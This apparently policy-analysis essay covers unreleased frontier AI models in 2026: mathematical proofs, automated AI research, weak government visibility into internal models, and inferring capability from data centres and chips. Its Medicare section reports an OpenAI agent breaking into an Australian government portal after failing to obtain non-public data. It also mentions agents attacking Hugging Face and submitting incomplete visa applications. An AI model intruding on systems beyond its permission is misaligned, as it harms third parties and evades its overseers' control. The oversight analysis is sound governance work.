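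On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 manuscripts produced by a model it had not released or named. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reported that OpenAI had set the model about 4,000 problems and published the results it considered significant, in 372 families of related papers. If each family answers one problem, about one problem in eleven yielded a published result. The claims include a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a well-known open question in theoretical computer science.

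Mathematicians had not confirmed these claims when OpenAI published them. The first withdrawals came within 24 hours, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). A sign error had invalidated an argument in one paper and affected two related ones, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems*, and OpenAI revised 14 others.

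Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) reports that about 42 per cent of the main results come with a version in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. That would be roughly 150 results if each family has one main result. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the manuscripts to be right or fixable but thinks some contain errors, possibly serious ones, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). He is worried about the majority that Lean hasn't checked. The independent mathematicians OpenAI consulted about the release have not endorsed the findings. So the exact number of open problems the model solved is unsettled, but it is very likely large.

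A Lean check can show that code proves something, but not that the accompanying paper contains the same proof. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026) reports that a Cambridge-led team found that the Lean code and the paper don't match for OpenAI's September solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. The team's leader still thinks the code solves the problem, and OpenAI says its models may have found two separate proofs.

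In late October the company claimed another major result, a proof that Yang–Mills theory, part of the mathematics of particle physics, rests on sound foundations. It is withholding the 1,147-page proof while five physicists decide what to do with it. Outsiders cannot use the model, and they cannot read the proof until the physicists publish it.

### The Riemann proof

The Riemann hypothesis, from 1859, concerns a function closely tied to the distribution of prime numbers. It states that all the function's zeros of interest have a real part of exactly one half. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof on 20 November as 17 million lines of Lean.

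The communities that maintain Lean and its mathematical library announced full confidence in the proof a day later. The Lean community blog's *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) describes how they checked it. The library already contained a statement of the hypothesis that experts had vetted. Dozens of people compiled Alpöge's code without errors, and two independent tools confirmed that his theorem was exactly the library's statement. Several proof checkers, written in different programming languages, then accepted the result. Two of these checkers have been formally proved unable to accept a false proof.

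This is very strong evidence that the hypothesis is true. Daniel Litt, a mathematician in Toronto, called the proof "exceedingly likely to be correct" but said that no human understands it yet, according to ENTER.CO's *Claude ayudó a probar la hipótesis de Riemann*. In late November the Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers a million dollars for a solution, still listed the problem as unsolved, according to IlSoftware.it's *Una delle prove matematiche più importanti di sempre passa il controllo*. The institute's rules require publication, general acceptance and a wait of at least two years, so the listing is weak evidence about whether the proof is right.

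The proof also bears on one of OpenAI's October manuscripts, which claims that the same function has no zeros with a real part above 7/8. That claim must be true if every relevant zero has a real part of one half, although OpenAI's argument for it could still be wrong.

It is harder to tell what the proof shows about unreleased models, because Alpöge did not say which version of Claude he used. International Business Times' *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Prove Riemann Hypothesis* noted the omission on the day. Mills's claim that it was an unreleased research version is plausible, since Anthropic had such a version by August. Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) reported on 10 August that an unreleased Claude had raised the share of zeros proven to obey the hypothesis from at least 41.6 per cent to at least 67.2 per cent. Nobody outside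 the company can tell whether the November model was the same one, or whether Claude Fable 5.2, released on 9 November, could have done as well.

Alpöge contributed to the result by working on the problem with Claude for about six weeks and steering it towards a promising approach, though he wrote that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line". According to Associated Press' *Anthropic worker claims to have solved a Holy Grail of math problems* (2026), he made the discovery on a Sunday night, messaged Amodei about announcing it, and went public that Friday, a day after the company's stock market debut. At most a small circle knew of the result for those five days.

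Some of the apparent lead of unreleased models may also come from bigger budgets. OpenAI put the computing for its ten August results at about $2,000 in total, at the prices it charges for a released model. Its Navier–Stokes effort reportedly took $15 million and 10,000 AI systems working in parallel. A rival state could spend that much on models that anyone can already use. To the extent that spending explains the results, unreleased models are less far ahead than the headlines imply.

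A proof about prime numbers gives no one a military advantage. Mills's sources also describe rapid advances in cybersecurity and AI research, but they give no figures. The figures for AI research come from the developers.

### What developers report about automated AI research

In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic said that Claude "leads" 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development as of August, up from under 1 per cent in February. By Anthropic's definition, Claude still works under human supervision when it leads. OpenAI said on 6 September that it had built an automated "research intern", which can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled person a few days. People still direct the work and set the priorities. Help Net Security reported that over half of the successful agent tasks lasting four to eight hours had needed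 a human to intervene.

GPT-6.2 Astra has since brought some of this ability to customers. OpenAI rated it High for AI self-improvement, a level it compares to giving every researcher a very capable assistant engineer. In the system card, quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI calls it "our first externally released model" to reach that level. The word "externally" leaves open whether an internal model got there earlier.

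For all these figures, the company designed its own measure, applied it to itself and decided when to publish. Anthropic even used its own models to make the ratings behind its 26 per cent. Any bias is hard to correct for, because a company raising money gains by looking as if its AI is close to building its successor, while one worried about regulation gains by looking further away.

The figures also don't measure speed. If Claude did its 26 per cent of the work instantly and the rest took as long as before, research would go 1/(1 − 0.26), or about 1.35, times as fast. The real effect could be larger because Claude also helps with work it doesn't lead, but the index alone falls well short of showing that research speed has doubled.

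Anthropic has found no sustained doubling of its pace of progress due to AI, although it said staff were four times as productive with Mythos Preview. This is probably because researchers still have to wait for experiments to finish and for computing power to become available, even when coding is faster. Anthropic's finding is a self-report too, but it is more believable than most, because a company selling AI has little commercial reason to play down what its AI can do.

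### The pressure to release

Competition limits how long a developer can hold back its best model. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI launched flagship models within ten days in November, according to TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026), and Anthropic cut its prices by a fifth. OpenAI charged a fifth less for GPT-6.2 Astra than for GPT-6 Astra, and released it days before Anthropic's stock market debut. A developer that kept its best model in-house for a year would risk losing customers to competitors that didn't. OpenAI says it is working to release the model behind the October manuscripts, though it gives no date.

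This is a good reason to expect lags to usually remain weeks or months. But a developer only has to sell a better model than its competitors do, and that model may be well short of its best. Mills's sources said that Anthropic and OpenAI had far more powerful unreleased models on 24 November, a week after GPT-6.2 Astra came out and about two weeks after Fable 5.2. As with Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic also sells Mythos 5.2, the version of Fable 5.2 with fewer safeguards, only to customers that pass its checks.

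Competition puts the most pressure on developers to release their best models when the leaders are close together. A developer far ahead could still win customers with its second-best model, so the pressure to release its best would be weakest in the situation a rival state fears.

### How months turn into capability

A lag matters more the faster models improve. Suppose some measure of ability, such as the length of task a model can complete, doubles every d months. The ability of a model t months behind is then lower by a factor of 2^(t/d). The table applies this formula to three of the lags above, with illustrative doubling times.

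| Lag | Ability doubles every 12 months | Every 4 months | Every 2 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 42 days (Mythos Preview before its announcement) | 1.1 times | 1.3 times | 1.6 times |
| 82 days (OpenAI's mathematics model, up to 29 November) | 1.2 times | 1.6 times | 2.5 times |
| Six months (GPT-4) | 1.4 times | 2.8 times | 8 times |

At the slowest rate of progress, a developer that delays a release by six months hides less than one doubling. At the fastest rate, a delay of less than three months hides more progress than the slowest rate would produce in a year. If progress speeds up, a developer could therefore shorten its delays every year while the gap between its unreleased and released models keeps growing.

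A hidden model can itself speed up AI progress, and Hendrycks and colleagues worry about a tenfold speed-up. Anthropic's finding suggests that the speed-up there is less than twofold, so six months of secrecy would conceal less than a year of ordinary progress. A decisive lead through internal deployment alone therefore looks unlikely for now. This estimate could soon be out of date, because the share of research that Claude leads rose from almost nothing to a quarter in six months.

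A model's abilities can also jump while the curve stays smooth. A model that manages tasks 1.6 times as long may be able to finish a break-in that its predecessor always abandoned halfway. In August Anthropic wrote that it didn't expect the techniques behind its partial result to lead to a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. An Anthropic employee announced a proof 102 days later, possibly using different techniques.

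## What governments know about their own developers' unreleased models

Most governments ask about an AI model when its developer is about to release it, so a model that stays in-house can go unnoticed for months or permanently. The rules vary considerably between countries, and the American rules have changed twice since 2023.

| Government | What developers give officials | When it starts | Models that never leave the company |
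|---|---|---|---|
| United States, October 2023 to January 2025 | Compulsory reports on very large training runs | Before or during training | Covered |
| United States, since June 2026 | Voluntary access for testing | Up to 30 days before trusted partners get the model | Only if the developer volunteers them |
| European Union | Model reports and incident reports | Mostly when the model goes on the market | Probably covered, in less detail |
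| United Kingdom | Access for testing, by agreement | Usually before release | Only if the developer agrees |
| China | Filings and security assessments | Before a service opens to the public | Exempt from the filing rule |

### The United States

For about fifteen months, American developers had to report to the government while they were still training a model. President Biden's executive order, published in the Federal Register as *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), set the reporting threshold at 10²⁶ training operations. Developers above it had to report their current and planned training, who held the model's weights, how they protected the weights, and how the model performed in adversarial tests. Anyone who acquired a very large computing cluster had to report its location.

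Donald Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, the day he returned to office. Few if any models had crossed the threshold by then, so officials probably learned little from the rule. But it applied early enough in development to cover models that their developers never meant to sell.

The scheme that replaced it sixteen months later is voluntary. Under the executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* of 2 June 2026, the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) uses a classified test of hacking ability to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers can give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. The order expressly creates no power to require a licence.

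A model that was very good at AI research but poor at hacking would fall outside this scheme, though the two skills probably go together, since both depend heavily on writing code. The timing is a bigger weakness. If the order had applied to Claude Mythos Preview, and Anthropic had counted back 30 days from its announcement on 7 April, officials would have got the model on 8 March, 12 days after Anthropic's staff did. If a developer never shares a model with partners, there is no date to count back from. Developers could solve this problem by asking officials to assess a model still under development, which the order allows but does not require.

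The administration can do more than the word "voluntary" suggests. According to RANE, a risk-intelligence firm, OpenAI confirmed on 26 June that, under pressure from the administration, it would at first limit its GPT-5.6 models to government-vetted organisations. The administration also acted to hold back Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. So it can delay a release if it knows about the model and cares enough, but this pressure doesn't stop the developer's own staff from using the model in the meantime.

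The White House announced on 3 August that it had finished its unpublished testing framework, but did not give the measures it would use or a start date (Wang, 2026, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*). The large companies have read the framework, but the government largely left open-source developers out of the preview (Stan, 2026, *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*). The legal group Protect Democracy sued for the records and got 132 pages, nearly all of them redacted. Marcus learned little from them beyond the names of two officials involved (2026, *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*). People who have not seen the framework cannot tell whether it covers developers' internal use of their models.

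In late September six companies signed the White House Accord, which commits them to internal and external reviews of their work. On 3 December they agreed on dates, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). Each will hire an external auditor by the end of the year and aims to have an independent board committee review its compliance by 31 January 2027. These arrangements mostly inform the companies themselves, and none of the milestones requires a company to tell officials which unreleased models it has.

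Trump has also set up a "Super Intelligence Force" to coordinate federal policy. Its members include the head of the Federal Trade Commission and the Pentagon's research chief, according to KUNR's *Trump names national intelligence chief Jay Clayton as new AI czar* (2026). Stan (2026) reported in October, in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, that the force has told developers to report incidents. Its recommendations are due in February 2027.

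Clayton is considering making such reports compulsory. In one case he cited, Anthropic agents submitted 20 incomplete visa applications through the State Department's website during tests between May and August, according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026). He wants talks with companies to be candid enough that "the government is informed" at each step. His request suggests that existing arrangements don't achieve this.

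### Europe, Britain and China

European law as written goes further, though nobody has tested its boundaries. The AI Act's rules for general-purpose models apply when a company places a model on the market, and Kwon and Casper argue that this can include internal models. Under one of the Act's recitals, a model counts as on the market once its provider builds it into a system and puts that system into service. The Act's definition of putting into service includes a company's own use, so a developer that connects a model to its code and servers for its staff has arguably met both conditions. The Act exempts systems that exist solely for scientific research, but Kwon and Casper don't think this exemption would cover AI that speeds up commercial model development.

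The EU's AI Office might still learn little about unreleased models. The Code of Practice, which developers can sign as a way of complying with the Act, calls for a detailed report on a model's capabilities and test results when the model goes on the market. For a model that stays inside the company, Kwon and Casper expect regulators to get mainly the company's safety framework, a high-level description of its procedures. This is hard to reconcile with the recital, because if internal use puts a model on the market, the detailed report should be due as well. Developers will presumably prefer the reading that requires them to report less.

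Two other duties can start before release. Signatories must report serious incidents at any stage of a model's life. Article 52 of the Act also requires a provider to notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will pass 10²⁵ training operations, and the provider may learn this before training ends. It is unclear, for the same reason as before, whether the notification duty applies to a model the provider never intends to sell.

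Most of the strongest models the AI Office supervises are American. If the broad reading of the Act prevailed, EU officials could have a legal right to information about American models that no federal rule gives the US government. But Kwon and Casper's reading concerns internal deployment within the EU, so it may not cover a new model that an American developer keeps on American servers with American staff.

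Britain's AI Security Institute tests models that developers choose to hand over, and no statute lets it demand one. On *Anthropic, OpenAI, and the New Frontier of Artificial Intelligence in National Security*, a podcast from Stanford University's Freeman Spogli Institute, OpenAI's head of national security policy, Sasha Baker, said both OpenAI and Anthropic have long-standing voluntary partnerships with the British institute and its American counterpart. Voluntary testing gives specialists early access to some very strong models, but it doesn't tell them which models a developer has kept back.

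China's main rule, the Interim Measures on generative AI services, has been in force since August 2023 and applies to companies that offer generative AI to the public in mainland China. If a service could sway public opinion, the provider must file its algorithm with the authorities and complete a security assessment. The measures expressly exempt organisations that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the mainland public, so a Chinese laboratory can run a model internally without filing anything under them.

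China's National Intelligence Law requires organisations to assist state intelligence work, and the Communist Party has committees inside many large companies, so officials can ask for much that the filing rule doesn't give them. Foreign analysts can't see whether they do, so they can't infer from the rule how much Beijing actually knows. Chinese analysts face much the same problem in judging what Washington knows about its developers' unreleased models.

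### Gaps that better paperwork won't close

Writing in January 2026, Kwon and Casper compared the EU's rules with two American state laws and a bill in Congress, and found that all of them left ways for an internal model to avoid scrutiny. The June order and the Accord came later, but the same problems apply to both.

Under the federal bill, a company that trained a very large model only to automate its own research would arguably have to hand over code, data and weights on request. But the bill's ban on non-compliant deployment applies only to systems that leave the company's custody. Kwon and Casper think a company could use such a model for years without complying, and that officials would find out only from a whistleblower or an eventual release. The state laws mention internal use and require companies to review their risk assessments before using a model "extensively" internally, but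 they don't define "extensively".

Internal models also change more often than products do, because no customers depend on a stable version. Kwon and Casper give the example of a system that its developer assesses in January and then modifies daily through February with further training and new tools. By March it may be much more capable, but if the company judged each change too small to report, regulators would still be relying on the January assessment. A single model can split into several variants that develop separately. The preview in the June order has the same weakness, since officials could test a model for 30 days and know little about the version that staff are using three months later.

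Several of the rules let officials demand documents, but officials must first know which company has something worth demanding, and this gap is the hardest to close. New York's law requires large developers to register, which identifies the companies but not which models they run. Both state laws require confidential quarterly summaries of internal risks, and state officials may pass reports on to other agencies, including federal ones. But companies write these summaries themselves, and regulators have no means of checking them. Kwon and Casper contrast this with American nuclear plants, where government inspectors work on site and can see monitoring data in real time.

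Incident reports don't supply the missing information either. Kwon and Casper point out that regulators may learn of an accident without having seen any of the normal operations that led to it. A company can also take a long time to discover an incident.

### An agent in the Medicare portal

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into a website belonging to Medicare, Australia's national health insurance system. The agent was using an unreleased model, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026). OpenAI had asked it to research medical spending, and it turned to the Medicare statistics portal after failing to get non-public data from a health statistics agency. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs what followed from nearly 100 pages of emails and messages that the Australian government released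 in November.

| Date in 2026 (Australian time) | Event |
|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent hacks into the portal and retrieves public and non-public data |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team records the breach, after reviewing billions of past test and training runs |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails an inbox that Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, keeps for tips from the public |
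| 11 September | The agency's staff find the email during a daily check |
| 15 September | The agency confirms the flaw, informs the Australian Signals Directorate (the country's signals-intelligence agency) and takes the portal offline |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute learn of the breach |

OpenAI emailed the agency 84 days after the agent got in, according to Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency*, and had known about the breach for at least 29 of those days. On 16 September the company published a new framework for reporting misaligned behaviour, with six example reports. The Medicare breach was not among them, probably because OpenAI puts cases that affect third parties on what it calls its "Slow Track". Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, made the breach public later that month.

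Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, apologised to an Australian parliamentary inquiry on 6 October. He said the company had wanted to understand more of the facts before contacting anyone, but now thinks it is better to warn people with partial information. He agreed that the breach "might not have been discovered" without OpenAI's email, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*.

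The damage seems to have been small. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records, and Services Australia rated the impact as low. But OpenAI had no record of the breach for almost two months, so even a government with a legal right to everything the company knew could not have learned of it from the company during that time. Since then, OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations worldwide about incidents involving its agents. It is spending over $500,000 a day to search about 50 petabytes of data for more incidents, using about 7,000 dedicated chips. A regulator without similar computing power couldn't repeat the search and would have to rely on OpenAI's account of the results.

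The case shows that knowing which models exist is different from knowing what they have done. It doesn't establish what American officials knew, because it concerns the Australian government, not OpenAI's home government.

### What officials know but don't publish

Public documents probably understate how much the American government knows. Sam Altman said in September that OpenAI had submitted Astra to the government's review and found the process "productive", but neither the companies nor the administration has to publish results or say who took part, as CBS News reported. So officials may have examined other models that nobody has mentioned.

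Tarun Chhabra, Anthropic's head of national security policy, said on the Stanford podcast that his job is to prepare policymakers, including people who do "reporting and analysis", for what is coming in AI. He also said that officials had asked for the company's own test results and then wanted to run the tests themselves. Baker said that what she discussed with governments had hardly changed in two years, under two administrations. If that's right, revoking Biden's order mattered less than it appeared to, because companies kept briefing officials without it.

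Another sign came from the White House's account of the 3 December meeting, which said that the officials and companies had "reiterated the government's assessment" that recent discoveries by AI companies in cryptography posed no "immediate and widespread threat". The discoveries have implications for the security of encryption now in use, according to TNOnline's *EUA*, a Brazilian report on the meeting. To reach a view, officials must have studied the discoveries in some depth or relied heavily on the companies to do so.

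Both company representatives think the government has too few people who can do this work, and Baker would like it to have ten times as much technical expertise. Officials who receive a model but lack the staff to test it properly will know mostly what the company tells them about it.

Governments have their own reasons for keeping quiet about what they learn. In the Medicare case, the agency's security chief told the minister's office that he would ask OpenAI not to publish anything about the breach without mutual agreement. Officials may have wanted time to fix the flaw and prepare a statement. Foreign observers would still be wrong to assume that a government knows only what it has announced.

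These channels would strengthen a rival's suspicion that American supervision disguises a state programme. The NSA, which decides which models are covered, also breaks into foreign networks. Clayton runs national intelligence as well as the AI task force. Chhabra is also responsible for getting the government the best available technology for national security. A Chinese analyst could reasonably see a test of a model's hacking ability as an agency trying out a new weapon.

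### What ignorance does to deterrence

A rival that fears a hidden lead will want the other country's government to deny that the lead exists. Even an honest denial is only as reliable as the government's knowledge of its developers' unreleased models.

In the worked model, a rival that saw a 20 per cent chance of a decisive lead would accept a reassuring report only if a leader with such a lead could fake the report less than about 44 per cent of the time. The same limit applies to honest mistakes, which mislead the rival just as much. Suppose the leader's government denies having a decisive lead unless it knows otherwise. If it knows nothing about its developers' models, it will always issue the denial, so the rival learns nothing and attacks. The denial prevents an attack only if the government would discover a decisive model more than about 56 per cent of the time.

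A government may falsely deny that a developer has a decisive model either because it hasn't found the model or because it is lying. Suppose it would find such a model 80 per cent of the time, but would then lie about it in two cases out of five. It would issue a false denial 52 per cent of the time, and the rival would attack. If the government always found the model and lied just as often, it would issue a false denial only 40 per cent of the time, and the rival would wait. Better information at home can therefore partly substitute for trust between governments.

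The rival must also have some idea of how much the government can find out. Washington's secrecy about its testing framework prevents this, because a foreign analyst can't tell whether the government examines every strong model or sees only what companies offer. Trump has added to the uncertainty. In September he put the American lead at a year or more, but Chhabra had put it at six to nine months on the podcast and Baker at about six. Trump may have been badly briefed or boasting, but a rival can't rule out that he was counting unreleased models, which is the only one of these explanations that would worry it.

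The statement on cryptography has a similar weakness. "Immediate and widespread" does not rule out a threat that is narrow or comes later, and a foreign intelligence service would be most concerned about a narrow threat to its own systems. The White House may have chosen the words only to calm the public. But without the assessment behind them, a rival cannot judge whether the White House was being careful or evasive.

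Promises are harder than denials because a government has to know what its companies will do as well as what they have done. If the United States and China agreed that no company would let a model design its successor without human supervision, an American company could, under the present rules, break the agreement without telling the US government. Chinese spies inside the company might find out first. The Chinese government would then have evidence of a broken promise and no reason to believe that American officials hadn't known. The GPT-5.6 episode suggests that the administration could restrain a company if it found out in time, so its main problem is finding out.

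A government can't protect a model it doesn't know about. If a rival stole such a model, American officials might make threats or refuse concessions because they still believed in a lead that the rival knew had vanished. This could plausibly lead to the kind of miscalculation that Fearon describes, except that here the leading country would hold the false belief.

A government's ignorance would do the most damage in the first days after an accident, when an early explanation might prevent retaliation. If the OpenAI agent had broken into a Chinese ministry instead of Medicare, Washington could not have explained it, because OpenAI's own security team didn't record the breach until August. If an American official had truthfully said in June that he knew nothing about it, his denial would have sounded the same as a cover-up.

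## What outsiders can infer about an unreleased model

A rival that doesn't trust Washington's denials can look for evidence itself. Data centres are hard to hide, chip sales leave records, staff talk to reporters, and models sometimes turn up on other people's networks. An external trace is any such evidence about an unreleased model that outsiders can see. Most traces reveal more about a developer's computing power than about what its best model can do.

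### Buildings and power

AI chips produce so much heat that their cooling equipment usually sits outside the building, where satellites can photograph it. Epoch AI, a research organisation, explains in its *Methodology* how it uses these photographs to estimate the power available to the computers. It counts the cooling units and their fans, estimates how much heat they can remove, and calculates the power from that. It also looks for backup generators and substations, and reads construction permits where local governments publish them. About 80 per cent of its power estimates should fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value.

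Misidentified equipment causes larger errors. Epoch AI mistook the air-cooled condensers at a Microsoft site in Wisconsin for cooling towers and estimated 1.5 gigawatts, which is unrealistic for a building of that size. Amazon's standard buildings can house tens of thousands of chips but have no obvious fans visible from outside. Sites also change quickly. When campaigners sued in April 2026 over the gas turbines powering Colossus 2, a data centre in Memphis, they thought there were 33. The regulator confirmed 46, and Cleanview, a data company, counted 59 in satellite images from mid-May.

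Satellite images are good for catching exaggeration. Elon Musk, whose company SpaceXAI owns Colossus 2, announced that the site had reached one gigawatt when images showed only about 350 megawatts of cooling, according to 3DTested's *Elon Musk's xAI Colossus 2 is nowhere near 1 gigawatt capacity*.

They are much worse at showing who uses a building and for what. AI companies rent capacity from cloud companies under deals that are often secret. Anthropic and Cursor, a maker of coding software, also use Colossus 2, so an analyst who credited the whole site to SpaceXAI would overestimate its computing capacity and underestimate that of the other companies.

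### Chips and spare capacity

Sales records give a broader count. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, report that Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Of the other 4.5 million, it attributes 1.12 million to China and the rest to small companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further work could trace many of these, leaving about a million chips unaccounted for. But a developer that rents its chips won't appear as their owner, and a purchase doesn't show what the buyer will run.

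An analyst could also estimate a developer's total computing capacity, subtract what it needs to serve customers, and treat the rest as internal, but the subtraction magnifies relative errors. Suppose a developer appears to have 100 units of capacity and customers use exactly 60. If the capacity estimate could be off by a factor of 1.4 in either direction, the true total is between 71 and 140, so the remainder is between 11 and 80.

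Developers also normally use a large share of their computing for work other than serving customers or training runs. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025*, drawing on press reports, attributes most of OpenAI's computing in 2024 to experiments, with less going to customers or to training runs. An analyst who assumed this computing was running a secret model would usually be wrong.

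### People, results and accidents

A developer's hiring can reveal its plans months in advance. A company that recruits many specialists in chip design or biology probably has plans in those fields. Two of the eight proposals for AI agreements that Koopmanschap and Barten compare would monitor where researchers work. Automated AI research makes hiring a less reliable sign, though, because a company whose models do more of the work may need fewer new people. To outsiders, its slower hiring would look the same as a slowdown caused by a shortage of money.

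Published results show the minimum that a developer's unreleased models can do. If a developer releases a correct proof, as OpenAI and Anthropic have done with models nobody else could use, then at least one of its systems can produce such a proof, perhaps with human help and a large budget. But the developer chooses what to publish, and a state worried about cyberattacks learns little from a mathematical proof.

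Security patches can give outsiders a minimum estimate of capability in a more worrying field, finding software flaws. If the makers of unrelated programs all fix old and obscure flaws within a few weeks, somebody has probably found a better way to look for them. A foreign analyst would have had good reason to watch for such a cluster after Anthropic gave defenders access to Mythos Preview. The patches alone wouldn't show whether a model, an older tool or a team of people had found the flaws, and there would be no patches for flaws that a government kept for its own use.

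An intrusion gives better evidence of what a model can do on a real network than a test its developer chose. But the victim may not notice the intrusion. Services Australia learned of the OpenAI agent in its Medicare portal only when OpenAI wrote to the agency. Hugging Face did notice when OpenAI's agents attacked the model-sharing site in July 2026, but even a victim that notices an attack can't easily tell whether it came from an unreleased model, a released one or skilled people.

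Leaks are the only trace here that can directly describe the model. The stray Mythos draft gave its name and Anthropic's own view of it. Staff accounts, such as those in the Axios report, are harder to use. Employees who want a pause have reason to stress the danger, those with shares in the company have reason to stress the progress, and both may know only their own part of the work. A signed letter deserves more weight than an anonymous remark because its signatories risk their jobs, but it is likely to contain warnings rather than measurements. A rival's intelligence service must also consider that a leak might have been planted.

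### From megawatts to models

Outsiders can use the power capacity of the Colossus 2 data center to estimate how many accelerators (chips built for AI) it can run. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (2026) puts the power available to the site's computing equipment at 946 megawatts. Dividing by 1.14, Epoch AI's allowance for equipment other than the AI servers, leaves 830 megawatts for the servers. In the site's first phase, 110,000 accelerators needed 210 megawatts, or 1.9 kilowatts each, including their share of the server. At that rate, 830 megawatts supports about 435,000 accelerators.

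SpaceX's stock market filing lists 440,000. This is reassuring but not independent confirmation, because Epoch AI relied on the same filing for its power figure. Epoch AI then checked the result against the cooling and the turbines.

Epoch AI estimates that these chips can perform 2.2 × 10²¹ operations a second at the 8-bit precision it thinks most frontier training uses. Ninety days is about 7.8 million seconds, so the site could perform at most 1.7 × 10²⁸ operations. Real training runs fall well short of this, partly because chips wait for data from each other. If they reach 40 per cent of peak speed, the largest run possible in 90 days is about 7 × 10²⁷ operations, or about 70 times the threshold in Biden's reporting order.

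If each task counts as a copy, the number of copies depends on how many accelerators a running model needs and how many tasks it can handle at once. The middle column below assumes that one model fills a standard rack of 72 accelerators and works on 100 tasks at once. Epoch AI's data support the first row, but the rows on sharing, speed and model size are rough assumptions.

| | Low | Middle | High |
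|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerators at the site | 314,000 | 440,000 | 616,000 |
| Share available to one developer | 25% | 100% | 100% |
| Share of peak speed reached in training | 30% | 40% | 50% |
| **Largest training run in 90 days (operations)** | 9 × 10²⁶ | 7 × 10²⁷ | 1.2 × 10²⁸ |
| Accelerators per running model | 144 | 72 | 8 |
| Tasks each running model handles at once | 20 | 100 | 100 |
| **Copies working at once** | 11,000 | 610,000 | 7.7 million |

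The training estimates differ by a factor of 13 and the estimates of copies by a factor of 700. Knowing the exact number of accelerators would only halve those factors, because most of the uncertainty is about how the developer uses the site.

Even the low figure is above the 10,000 copies in Hendrycks and colleagues' example of an intelligence recursion. The copies in that example work at 100 times human speed, and faster copies need more chips each, so the site might not be able to run it. Still, an analyst who wanted to show that a known data centre had room for something alarming could easily do so.

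These numbers go out of date quickly. Epoch AI finds that the computing capacity of the largest AI site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) reports that by November, Anthropic and Amazon's site at New Carlisle, Indiana, had overtaken Colossus 2 with about 1,037 megawatts. Colossus 2 should reach 1,531 megawatts in early 2027, which would raise the middle estimate for training to about 1.1 × 10²⁸ operations.

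### Why computing power doesn't fix capability

Even a perfect estimate of the computing power used to train a model wouldn't reveal how good the model was. GPT-5 is the clearest example. Each earlier numbered generation of GPT had used about 100 times as much computing power in training as the one before. But according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), GPT-5 very likely used less than its predecessor, GPT-4.5, though the exact figures are uncertain. GPT-5 was still better than GPT-4.5 at many useful tasks, including coding and search.

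Until recently, developers used about 100 times as much computing power for pre-training, in which a model learns from a vast amount of text, as for the post-training that follows. Around September 2024, researchers made much more post-training worthwhile by training models to reason through problems. Epoch AI roughly estimates that the new techniques let developers get the same performance with a tenth of the pre-training. In its example, a model that would have needed $200 million of pre-training and $2 million of post-training now needs $20 million and $2 million.

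An analyst who ranked unreleased models by computing power in mid-2025 would therefore have put GPT-5 behind its predecessor. Analysts can also overestimate a model this way, as GPT-4.5 shows. Josh You, an Epoch AI analyst quoted in Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, believes OpenAI thought this very large model was worse at coding than Anthropic's smaller Claude 3.6 Sonnet.

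Hendrycks and colleagues' correlation of more than 95 per cent between computing power and test scores doesn't contradict this. A correlation can be very strong across models whose training computing power differs by factors of thousands and still be a poor guide to which of the two strongest models is better, and rivals are mostly interested in the strongest models.

Epoch AI expected the GPT-5 effect to be temporary. Once post-training uses as much computing power as pre-training, developers can't keep multiplying it cheaply, and larger runs should matter again. So computing power may be a better guide in some years than in others, and outsiders may not know which years those are until the models come out.

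It is also unclear which computing to count toward a model. OpenAI's spending on computing for research and development rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025, even though the final training run for its flagship model got smaller. The spending total could rise because it includes experiments. A developer might also use a large model to write training data for a smaller one. Epoch AI asks whether the smaller model's total should then include the computing that went into the larger one. If the larger model never leaves the company, an outsider who examined only the smaller one would miss most of the effort behind it.

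### What inspectors could see without permission

People who design checks for future AI treaties have studied what a state could detect without the developer's cooperation. Koopmanschap and Barten consider facilities of different sizes, measured in equivalents of Nvidia's H100 chip. The last column below adds how much training each could do in 90 days at 40 per cent of peak speed.

| Size in H100 equivalents | Approximate power | What is visible from outside | Operations in 90 days |
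|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 megawatts | A large site that would be difficult to hide | 6 × 10²⁶ |
| 10,000 | 10 megawatts | Cooling equipment unusual for such a small building | 6 × 10²⁵ |
| 1,000 | 1 megawatt | Chillers like those on hospitals and hotels | 6 × 10²⁴ |
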